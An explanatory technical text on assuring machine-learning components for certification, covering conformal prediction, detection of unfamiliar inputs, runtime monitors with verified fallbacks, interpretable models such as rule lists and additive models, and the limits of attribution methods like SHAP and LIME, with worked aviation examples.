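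Conformal prediction gives a guarantee even if the scores are badly calibrated. It replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%:

1. Set aside n examples with known labels that played no part in training.
2. For each, calculate a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right label. A high score means that the model did badly.
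3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 examples, this is the 90th.
4. For a new input, include every label whose score does not exceed that value.

Suppose the 90th score is 0.75, so the set includes every label with a confidence of at least 0.25. A model that detects air traffic assigns one image confidences of 0.1 for background, 0.7 for helicopter and 0.2 for aeroplane. The set contains only "helicopter". For another image the confidences are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the set contains all three labels, which shows that the model cannot tell them apart.

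If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right label. This holds for any network and any data distribution.

The guarantee is an average over all inputs, however. If 80% of images are from daytime and 20% from dusk, the sets could contain the right label 95% of the time for daytime images but only 70% for dusk images, and the overall figure would still be 90%. To allow only one error in a billion, the method needs about a billion examples, and with fewer it has to include every label. The guarantee still holds for a weak model, but the sets are large and may not help a pilot. The MLEAP team tried the method only briefly, and EASA concludes that linking it to generalisation guarantees needs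 more work.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

All these figures assume that the inputs in service resemble the ones in the test. A certified system therefore needs some way to notice when they do not, which engineers call out-of-distribution detection. Cima and colleagues describe several kinds of detector:

- The system checks explicit operating conditions, such as altitude, speed, location and time of day, against the ranges in the operational design domain.
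- It measures properties of the image, such as brightness and contrast, over the whole picture or in parts of it. A camera may be dazzled in only one corner.
- An autoencoder, a second neural network, compresses each image to a few numbers and tries to rebuild it. It has practised on the training images, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike them.
- Several models process the same input. They tend to disagree more on unfamiliar data, because nothing in training made them agree there.

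The first two are easy to understand and test, but they depend on someone having chosen the right quantities. An autoencoder can detect differences that nobody listed, though it is hard to define a normal range for its internal values. An image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values, and every practical detector reduces them to far fewer. If the reduced version looks unusual, so does the original, but an unusual image can have an ordinary reduced version. Correcting the image first does not solve this, because a very dark picture that software has brightened passes a brightness check but still lacks the detail of one taken in good light.

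A detector can miss an unfamiliar input or raise a false alarm about a familiar one, and a stricter threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of those but flags 1% of familiar images. Among 100,000 images, it raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. At 30 images a second, that is about 18 false alarms a minute, so a practical system would have to wait for several alarms in a row before reacting.

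The miss rate limits how much safety the detector adds. If it misses one unfamiliar input in ten, it can reduce the errors from such inputs about tenfold. Reducing them by a factor of a million would need a miss rate of one in a million. To demonstrate that rate by the rule of three, engineers would have to find three million unfamiliar test inputs, and the detector would have to catch them all. A miss rate measured on snow scenes is also weak evidence of the miss rate on smoke. Cima and colleagues want applicants to analyse the remaining chance that unfamiliar data go undetected, because no performance guarantee applies to those data.

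### Monitors and verified fallbacks

A detector is useful only if the system can respond safely to its alarms. In the general arrangement, called runtime assurance, a monitor watches the complex component and, when necessary, switches control to a simpler one that engineers have verified. ASTM standard F3269 for unmanned aircraft uses this arrangement.

Cima and colleagues describe an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to find the centre line of the runway. A monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it has strayed too far, if a conventional vision program's output differs greatly from the network's, or if an autoencoder flags the images as unfamiliar. The designers did not rely on the autoencoder for safety. The navigation check is more valuable because it uses different sensors and does not involve machine learning.

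Cima and colleagues doubt that the arrangement works for every function. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but stopping on a runway may be dangerous, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. For a system that looks for other air traffic, a monitor that noticed every missed aircraft would have to be at least as capable as the system it monitors. Even a perfect monitor could only detect that the function had failed, and could not take over from it. They conclude that the network, the tracking software and the detector should together have a high assurance level, and that adding a fallback must not lower it. Daedalean has a commercial interest in networks that can meet such a level on their own, but the argument about air traffic holds regardless.

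Obstacle avoidance in cars suits the arrangement better. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, place a learned driving system under the supervision of a conventional detector that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The detector does not need to recognise an obstacle, only to notice that something is there. Its developers proved that it finds any obstacle whose height y at distance x satisfies

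y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the detector is certain to find an obstacle 0.7 metres high at 50 metres. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from about 78 km/h. The proof thus leads to a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time, however bad the learned system is at seeing obstacles.

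In an earlier version, the safety layer could respond to a missed obstacle only with a full stop, which made the car overcautious. In the new version, it first sends the violated limits to the learned system and requests another plan. If that plan also fails the check, the safety layer stops the car. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action is always safe under three assumptions: the check never passes an unsafe action; the car starts in a state where a safe action exists, and every safe action leads to another such state; and the sensor and surroundings stay within the limits of the proof. Someone still has to check the third assumption during operation, which again requires detecting unfamiliar conditions. The guarantee also covers only collisions with obstacles, not errors such as misreading a traffic light.

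Where a suitable fallback exists, it also reduces the testing needed to demonstrate a low failure rate. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback together fail once in every 10,000 times they are needed. If these failures are independent, the system fails about once in 10 million hours, the limit for a hazardous failure. Demonstrating that rate on the complete system would take 30 million failure-free hours. Demonstrating each part's rate separately would take 3,000 failure-free hours for the model and 30,000 successful interventions for the monitor and fallback, many of which engineers could stage on a test track or in simulation.

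The calculation depends heavily on the model and the fallback failing independently. If one in every 100 dangerous failures of the model has a cause that also disables the fallback, such as dense fog that blinds both camera and lidar, the system fails about once in 100,000 hours. It would then meet the limit for a major failure but exceed the limit for a hazardous failure by a factor of 100.

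## Models built to be readable, and what they cost in accuracy

Engineers can use a model that nobody understands if they add a monitor and a fallback. They can also avoid the problem by choosing a kind of model that people can read and fitting it to the data. There are several families of such models, and the quickest way to understand them is to follow one prediction from each.

### Four ways to reach an answer

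*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of a scoring system, a model that adds up points. An algorithm learned this one from criminal records, and it estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of release. Earlier arrests add one point at each of two thresholds. An arrest under a local ordinance adds a point, as does an age of 18 to 24, and an age of 40 or more subtracts one. A 45-year-old who passes both arrest thresholds and has a local-ordinance arrest scores 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, which a table converts into a risk of 73.1%.

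In the simplest kind of decision tree, a rule list, each question either settles the answer or leads to the next question. Rudin's example predicts arrest within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
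4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 22-year-old with one prior offence matches none of the first three rules, so the prediction is no arrest. The list looks handmade, but an algorithm found it by minimising

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

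g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability of death, and g converts it to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The starting value is β₀, and f₁ is the curve for the first input. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, which people can inspect as coloured maps.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted such a model to pneumonia deaths. Its age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero near 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86. The starting value is about −2.2, or a risk of 10%. If an 86-year-old's other values contribute nothing, the total is −1.85, or a risk of 13.6%. A fever above 41.5°C adds about one point and raises that patient's risk to 30%.

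In a concept bottleneck model for images, one part of the network scores named concepts, and a second part predicts the label from those scores alone. Suppose a photograph of a bird scores 0.9 for "long beak", 0.8 for "brown head" and 0.1 for "red wing". With invented weights of 2, 1 and −3 for these concepts, species A gets 2.3 points. Species B, with weights of −1, 1 and 3, gets 0.2, so the model chooses A. If a person sees that the wing is red and changes its score from 0.1 to 1, A falls to −0.4, B rises to 2.9 and the label changes to B.

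These structures give a certifier back some of the checks that a deep network rules out:

| Model | Check every rule | Correct one | Trace it to a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring system | Read five lines and six possible totals | Change a point value | Justify each line separately |
| Tree or rule list | Follow every path to its end | Change or delete a rule | Turn each path into a low-level requirement |
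| Additive model | Inspect every curve | Flatten or redraw a curve | Compare a curve with a requirement such as "risk must not fall as fever rises" |
| Concept bottleneck | Read the weights from concepts to labels | Override a wrong concept score during use | Write requirements for the named concepts |

A decision tree also lets testers group equivalent inputs, as they do with ordinary software. If the tree treats all men aged 18 to 20 the same way, one man aged 19 can represent them all. A verifier can prove some properties of a deep network, but engineers cannot find the weights behind a single rule and change only those. The concept bottleneck model in the table only partly shares the tree's advantages, because it uses a deep network to turn pixels into concepts.

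### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a straight-line effect for each input. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random survivor, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect.

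Another team member's method learned readable rules from the same data. It was less accurate, but one of its rules linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, the researchers asked the doctors about this rule at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

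The rule was therefore true of the data, but a hospital that used it to decide admissions would have sent asthmatic patients home and withheld the care that had kept them alive. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had received the same care.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. It could have removed the asthma input or retrained the networks without asthmatic patients, but it decided against using them because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same asthma pattern, but the team could correct it by changing one weight from negative to zero or positive.

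Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. In their additive model, which had 56 terms, asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to be protective, which the original project had not noticed. The curve for heart rate also revealed that the data contained no values between 40 and 120, because the hospitals had recorded normal rates as zero.

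The readable model lost no accuracy here. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees (a sum of many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) and 0.843 for logistic regression. Caruana (2022) says in a later talk that the unrepaired model is right for a health insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under existing care. The model needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatment.

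### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She reasons that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also argues that opaque models are often no more accurate, and calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least as a general rule for data with meaningful features.

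One piece of evidence is a comparison with COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, but on data from one Florida county its error rates were similar to those of the rule list above. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. In another project, Rudin helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid. The performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%, but the team improved the predictions significantly by correcting data errors they found when reading the results.

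Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate readable models in many fields. For a given dataset, take every model f that satisfies

error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Rudin calls this collection the Rashomon set, a name that alludes to a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A finite dataset often cannot separate a great many models that are almost equally accurate but make different predictions. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin presents this as a theory and not as a theorem. It gives less hope where only a few complicated models perform well.

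One policy proposal would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker proposal would require developers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker one would suit certification well, because an assessor could then see how much accuracy the applicant gains by using an opaque model.

### Measured gaps on tables

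Rudin's view should fare best on tabular data, where every column has a meaning. The strongest readable method in recent comparisons is usually the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that builds its curves from many small trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 tables. EBM performed best, by a clear margin when predicting numbers but only slightly when predicting classes.

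EBM also matched opaque models in a study of heart attacks. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on a health survey of 442,067 Americans to recognise people who had already had a heart attack. EBM reached an AUC of 0.843 and the best opaque model 0.844. Removing two inputs that result from a heart diagnosis had already lowered EBM's AUC by about 0.05, some fifty times the gap between the two models. The ten models look much like a Rashomon set, because the most accurate ones were nearly tied but EBM's predictions had a correlation of only 0.83 with those of the newest opaque models.

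At a single risk threshold, EBM detected a smaller share of heart attacks in women than in men, with an average gap of 12.8 percentage points. The researchers reduced the gap to 1.0 point by editing the terms that involve sex and adjusting each group's starting value. But using separate thresholds for women and men reduced it to 1.3 points and worked about as well for an opaque model, so narrowing the gap did not require a readable model. With EBM, the researchers could still see how sex affected the score, which was mostly in combination with age, general health and smoking.

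A broader benchmark is less favourable. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, selected 51 datasets from 1,053 and rated models by Elo, the system used for chess players. A lead of 400 points means that a model should win ten comparisons for every one it loses. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the ratings for late 2026, including these:

| Model | Readable | Elo rating | Average amount by which the best method's error is lower |
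|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 1,410 | 17.1% |
| EBM | Yes | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 33.8% |

At these ratings, EBM would beat Kumo-Tabular about once in 58 comparisons. Elo counts narrow and wide wins equally, so the last column is more useful for judging how much accuracy is lost by using EBM. On a dataset where EBM has an error of 10%, the best method would have an error of about 8%. The difference between EBM and boosted trees, long the standard choice for tables, is much smaller.

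Opaque models have improved quickly. In June 2025, Erickson and colleagues still counted boosted trees among the strong contenders, but by late 2026 LightGBM was 547 points behind the leader and EBM was 703 behind. The new leaders are tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. They take the labelled examples as input together with each new case and predict without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports similar leads for its own models. Tabular foundation models are harder for a certifier to trace than an ordinary network, because every prediction depends on the supplied examples as well as the weights.

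Other studies report mixed results. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) ranked EBM above XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, on a collection of tabular regression datasets. A review, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), cites one study that found a limited accuracy penalty across 16 pharmaceutical tasks and another that found no direct trade-off in public policy. The accuracy penalty on tabular data therefore ranges from nothing to a substantial share of the error, and developers have to measure it for their own task.

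### Images and sensor data

A pixel has no meaning of its own, so a readable image model first needs meaningful features. Rudin points to prototype networks, which compare parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were built from. More recent studies of concept bottlenecks are less encouraging.

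Much of this work uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with notes on features such as beak shape. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives an accuracy of 91.9% for an opaque reference model, while reported accuracies for widely used concept models are above 70%. The set-ups differ, so the gap between these figures is not an exact measure of the accuracy lost by making a model readable.

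Even the 70% figure may overstate what the named concepts contribute. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers the human notes for each photograph instead of predicted concepts, and the best classifier identified only 37.5% of the birds. The notes contain mistakes, so 37.5% is not a strict limit, but it suggests that the concept models get much of their accuracy from something else.

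A score labelled "curved beak" may also carry information about the species as a whole, a problem researchers call leakage. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted the network to small patches of the image, the accuracy recoverable from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the network often judged the body, wings and tail by looking at the head. Leakage also undermines corrections, since a person who changes the beak score may unknowingly change the evidence for a species.

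*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which some concept models still recognised more than 85% of images from 100 classes when the "concepts" were random strings of letters. Both of their final steps were linear, which is equivalent to having a single linear step, so the models could classify images without relying on what the concepts meant. Adding a non-linear step between the two fixes this fault. Training the concept model to imitate an opaque one also narrowed the accuracy gap, but the paper says that a bottleneck usually reduces accuracy. The objection that readable models are less accurate therefore still largely holds for camera-based functions.

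Sensor streams probably fall between tables and images. If engineers can summarise a vibration recording by its peak and main frequency, they have a table and can use an additive model. A raw recording is more like an image, because a single reading means little. TabArena's first version excluded data with dependencies over time, so its ratings cannot be used to measure how much accuracy engineers lose by summarising a recording. BeyondArena, a second benchmark that Cheng and colleagues used, includes tables whose test data come from a later period. Its only readable models are linear, and they ranked in the last three places at predicting numbers.

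### When a readable model becomes too large

A decision tree six levels deep can have 64 endpoints, and one 20 levels deep can have more than a million. Billa and colleagues capped their trees at six levels because deeper ones would be hard to interpret. Additive models can also be hard to interpret when they have many terms. Caruana and colleagues trained one with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was as accurate as boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.783, but they showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients rather than presenting the full model.

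That may be enough for a doctor with one patient, but an assessor has to check the whole model. At five minutes a term, this would take about nine working weeks, which is feasible for a critical system. Overlapping terms are harder to check. The model has separate curves for hospital stays in the last three, six and twelve months, and these inputs rise together, so no single curve shows the full effect of frequent stays.

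The curves can also be hard to read. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the shapes methods such as EBM produce for pairs of inputs are too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each pair to a simple smooth shape. On six tabular datasets, it matched standard additive models in accuracy and came close to models that leave the shapes for pairs unrestricted.

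### Small changes in the data or the input

A readable model can also change greatly when the data change slightly. Most tree algorithms choose one question at a time, starting with the one that best separates the examples. Suppose that among 1,000 machine records, a question about temperature leaves 100 errors and one about vibration leaves 101. Two new records that only the vibration question classifies correctly would reverse the order. The algorithm would then start with vibration and might choose different questions all the way down, although the accuracy would hardly change.

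Rudin sees an advantage in having many good models, because experts can choose one that makes sense to them. It also makes certification harder, because an assessor who has approved every rule may face an entirely new set after retraining. Caruana and colleagues estimated the instability of their pneumonia model by training it 100 times on resampled data and drawing error bars around each curve. The bars were fairly narrow around a jump in risk at age 67, which may be connected with retirement. They were wide above age 100, where the curve falls, so the team suspected this drop was not real.

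Readability does not make a model robust to small changes in the input either. The linear classifier that failed on 99% of altered handwritten digits could be written as a single weighted sum. Rudin's rule list predicts an arrest for a man with no prior offences if he is assessed the day before his 21st birthday, and no arrest if he is assessed on the birthday itself. But anyone can see that jump by reading the list, and for a small tree engineers can calculate the distance from any input to the nearest input that gets a different answer, without a specialised verifier.

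## Explaining an opaque model after training

Readable models are still less accurate than opaque networks on camera images, so developers often keep an opaque network and use a separate program to produce post-hoc explanations of its outputs. Most of these programs produce attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to one output. For certification, the scores have to be faithful, meaning they match what the model computes.

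### Heatmaps and local copies

The simplest attribution method calculates how much a slight change to each pixel of an image would change a network's score for a given label. It finds this rate of change, called the gradient, with much the same calculation as in training. It then draws the result as a heatmap, in which the brightest pixels are the ones that affect the score most.

A gradient describes only tiny changes. Suppose an output rises in step with an input until the input reaches 1, and then stays level. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although an input of 0 would have given an output lower by 1. Integrated gradients, a later method, compares the input x with a baseline b, such as a black image:

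score of input j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × average gradient for input j on the straight line from b to x

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores of all inputs add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) doesn't need gradients or weights. It imitates the network near one input with a model that a person can read. For an image, as Cima and colleagues describe it, the procedure is this:

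1. Divide the picture into patches of connected pixels.
2. Make many copies with different patches greyed out.
3. Run the network on each copy and record the probability of the label.
4. Fit a weighted sum to the results. Copies closer to the original count more, and only a few patches may have a weight.

The output is a short list of patches with their weights. Someone has to decide how wide the neighbourhood should be and how many patches to allow. A wider neighbourhood makes the imitation less accurate, and a longer list is harder to read.

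### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP, a widely used tool, applies them to the inputs of a model. Consider a cockpit warning that sounds if the aircraft is low (x₁) and either its wheels are up (x₂) or it is sinking fast (x₃):

x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)

All three conditions hold, so the warning sounds. To divide the credit, start from a baseline with all three off and switch them on one at a time, in every possible order:

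| Order | Input that sets off the warning |
|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | x₂ |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | x₃ |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | x₁ |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | x₁ |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | x₁ |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | x₁ |

Low altitude sets off the warning in four of the six orders and scores 2/3. The other two inputs score 1/6 each. For n inputs, the formula is

score of i = sum over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is a set of inputs already switched on, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output with only those inputs on. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

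*RoSHAP* (2026) repeats the usual argument for the method, which is that SHAP is the only additive attribution with three desirable properties. The scores add up correctly, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. But somebody still has to choose v, and with it the baseline. The same warning gets very different scores from different starting points:

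| Baseline | Low (x₁) | Wheels up (x₂) | Sinking fast (x₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All off: high, wheels down, not sinking fast | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Cruise: high, wheels up, not sinking fast | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal landing: low, wheels down, not sinking fast | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average over all eight combinations | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

All of these rows are calculated correctly, but they use different baselines. Low altitude explains why the aircraft is in trouble when the baseline is cruise, but not when it is a normal landing, because landing aircraft are also low. The all-off baseline is unusual because it represents an aircraft flying high with its wheels down, which rarely happens. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that some versions of Shapley values are sensitive to such arbitrary baselines.

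Exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical, because n inputs have 2ⁿ possible sets. SHAP therefore uses a sample of these sets, and for images it can block out whole groups of pixels.

### Counterfactuals and examples

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that leads to a different output. The program searches for the smallest change that alters the output. In the warning example, climbing would stop the warning, but lowering the wheels would not, because the aircraft would still be sinking fast. Anyone can easily check a counterfactual by running the model on it.

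The smallest change to an image that alters a network's output is often useless to a person as an explanation. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) points out that an explanation which lists the inputs to change is also an adversarial example. If brightness changes of eight levels spread over the whole picture make the network classify a runway as a taxiway, an explanation that lists those changes is true of the network but gives a pilot nothing to act on.

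Example-based methods return images instead of scores. They may find training images that resemble the current one, or the images that most strongly activate part of the network. The reader then has to guess which similarities mattered.

### One warning, several explanations

Different methods can disagree about the same input even when each works as designed. To calculate gradients for the warning, we can write the rule as x₁(x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃), which gives the same result whenever the inputs are 0 or 1. With everything on, the scores are:

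| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, all-off baseline | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Shapley values, all-off baseline | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| LIME-style weighted sum, all eight combinations counted equally | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The gradient assigns the wheels no importance because the fast descent would keep the warning on without them. An engineer would be wrong to conclude from this that the warning ignores the wheels. With a narrower neighbourhood, the LIME-style scores move towards those of the gradient. An applicant who reports only one method has therefore also chosen which question about the model to answer, perhaps without noticing.

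### Does the explanation depend on the model?

Nobody knows the right scores for a large network, so researchers have looked for tests that a faithful method should at least pass. Adebayo and colleagues devised several in 2018, which Cima and colleagues summarise. One test compared heatmaps from a trained network with heatmaps from an untrained one. Another compared them with heatmaps from a network trained on the same images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. A faithful heatmap should change in both tests, because the second network has learned either nothing or something different.

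Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which builds its heatmap from the network's later layers, passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals to get a cleaner picture, failed. The paper also compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any information about the network. A heatmap that neatly traces a helicopter looks convincing because it follows the outlines, as the edge detector's output does.

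Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement. In an example from Rudin, a program drew two heatmaps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "husky" and one for "flute". The two looked much the same, so a viewer could see which parts of the image the network used but not why it assigned either label.

Explanations can also change sharply when the input barely changes. Suppose a model returns the higher of two altimeter readings. With readings of 1,010 and 1,000 metres, the output is 1,010. If the readings swap places, the output stays the same, but the gradient and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero both move all the credit from one altimeter to the other. Shapley values with that baseline change only from 510 and 500 to 500 and 510. The sharp change is still faithful, because the model does switch from one instrument to the other. A stable explanation is easier to use,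 but stability alone is not evidence that it is right.

Other shifts in attributions are harder to justify. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cites work in which attributions changed under transformations that preserved the meaning of the input.

A dishonest supplier could exploit some of these weaknesses. LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs, many of which are unlike anything a real sensor would record. If a model relies on a forbidden feature for real data but not for these altered inputs, the explanation can omit that feature. An assessor who has only the supplier's explanations cannot rule this out.

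### Close to guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tested explanations on two questions with checkable answers: whether raising an input raises the output, and whether the output reacts to that input at all. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, trained ten networks on each, and picked 20 test examples at random. To find the right answer, they made 20 copies of an example, changed one input in each copy by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on the copies.

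SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image test was harsh because it evaluated single pixels, while people normally use heatmaps to find regions. The tabular result is harder to excuse, because SHAP's users routinely read its scores one feature at a time.

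The accompanying theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and also linear, meaning that where a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's score depends only on its own effect. Both SHAP and integrated gradients qualify. If the possible models include enough functions made of straight pieces, as neural networks do, and the baseline reaches beyond the neighbourhood in question, then any test based on such a score satisfies

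specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting that a model reacts to the input, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly identifying a model that does not. A test with 80% sensitivity will raise a false alarm at least 80% of the time for some model that ignores the input. By these two measures, it does no better than randomly answering "reacts" 80% of the time.

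For example, if a model f has only one input, completeness requires the score to equal f(x) − f(b), where b is the baseline. With b = 0 and x = 1, the score is zero both for a model that always returns 0 and for one that returns 1 − |2x − 1|. The first model's output never changes, but the second's rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and is falling steeply when it returns to 0 at x = 1. The score measures the net change in output from the baseline, while the engineer wants to know how the output responds to small changes around the actual input.

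The theorem does not rule out useful attributions. All the usual methods work on linear models, and gradients correctly describe the effects of sufficiently small changes to the input. Because the theorem is a worst-case result, it does not by itself show that SHAP fails on a particular network. The experiments tested whether ordinary training avoids the bad cases, and it mostly did not.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a 5% change in an input can move the output by more than 1%, and the model's output never changes faster than its input, as in the Lipschitz networks described earlier. By their formula, five random trials detect such a reaction with 92% probability and never raise a false alarm. For ten inputs that change together, such as the pixels of a watermark, the number of trials needed rises to about 20,000, which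 is still few for a computer.

### When an irrelevant input scores highest

Some critics object to the Shapley scores themselves, even when a computer calculates them exactly. Their simplest example has two inputs, each 0 or 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 whatever the value of x₂, so only x₁ matters for this prediction. Yet with the average over all four rows as the baseline, x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues also give continuous versions of the example, so the problem is not confined to yes-or-no inputs.

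To find out how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant rules with four yes-or-no inputs. They called an input irrelevant if it appears in no minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. In 61.72% of the rules, an irrelevant input scored higher than a relevant one for at least one prediction, but this happened in only about 10% of all predictions. An irrelevant input had the highest score in 1.9% of the rules and in fewer than 0.2% of predictions. The rules are tiny and artificial, and most are nothing like a model that someone would train.

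One reply is that Shapley scores and logical relevance measure different things. In the table above, learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25 as long as x₁ is unknown, and the score of 0.25 reflects this. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that users were promised a score of zero for any feature without influence on the prediction. That promise is ambiguous. In the formal version, an input gets zero if it makes no difference in any combination, and x₂ does make a difference when x₁ is 0. The mathematics is therefore sound, but an engineer who reads the score as "x₂ mattered here" will be misled.

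Other defenders, quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, point to discoveries in leading journals and to the more than 34,000 citations that the original SHAP paper had received by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. That is true, but a discovery confirmed by later experiments would be some evidence in SHAP's favour.

The critics want to keep Shapley's formula but change the function v, as *The Explanation Game* (2025) also proposes. In their version, v(S) is 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-input example, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. For the cockpit warning, the scores are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

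Létoffé and colleagues compared their new tool's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, average agreement ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small table of flower measurements, which is more mixed than the "essentially no correlation" they reported. For complex models, the tool checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, which is much weaker than a proof.

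### Inputs that carry the same information

Correlated inputs cause a further problem, whichever formula is used. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of inputs in order) at once. The computer-checked proof needs little more than the Rashomon effect from the previous section, the existence of many equally good models.

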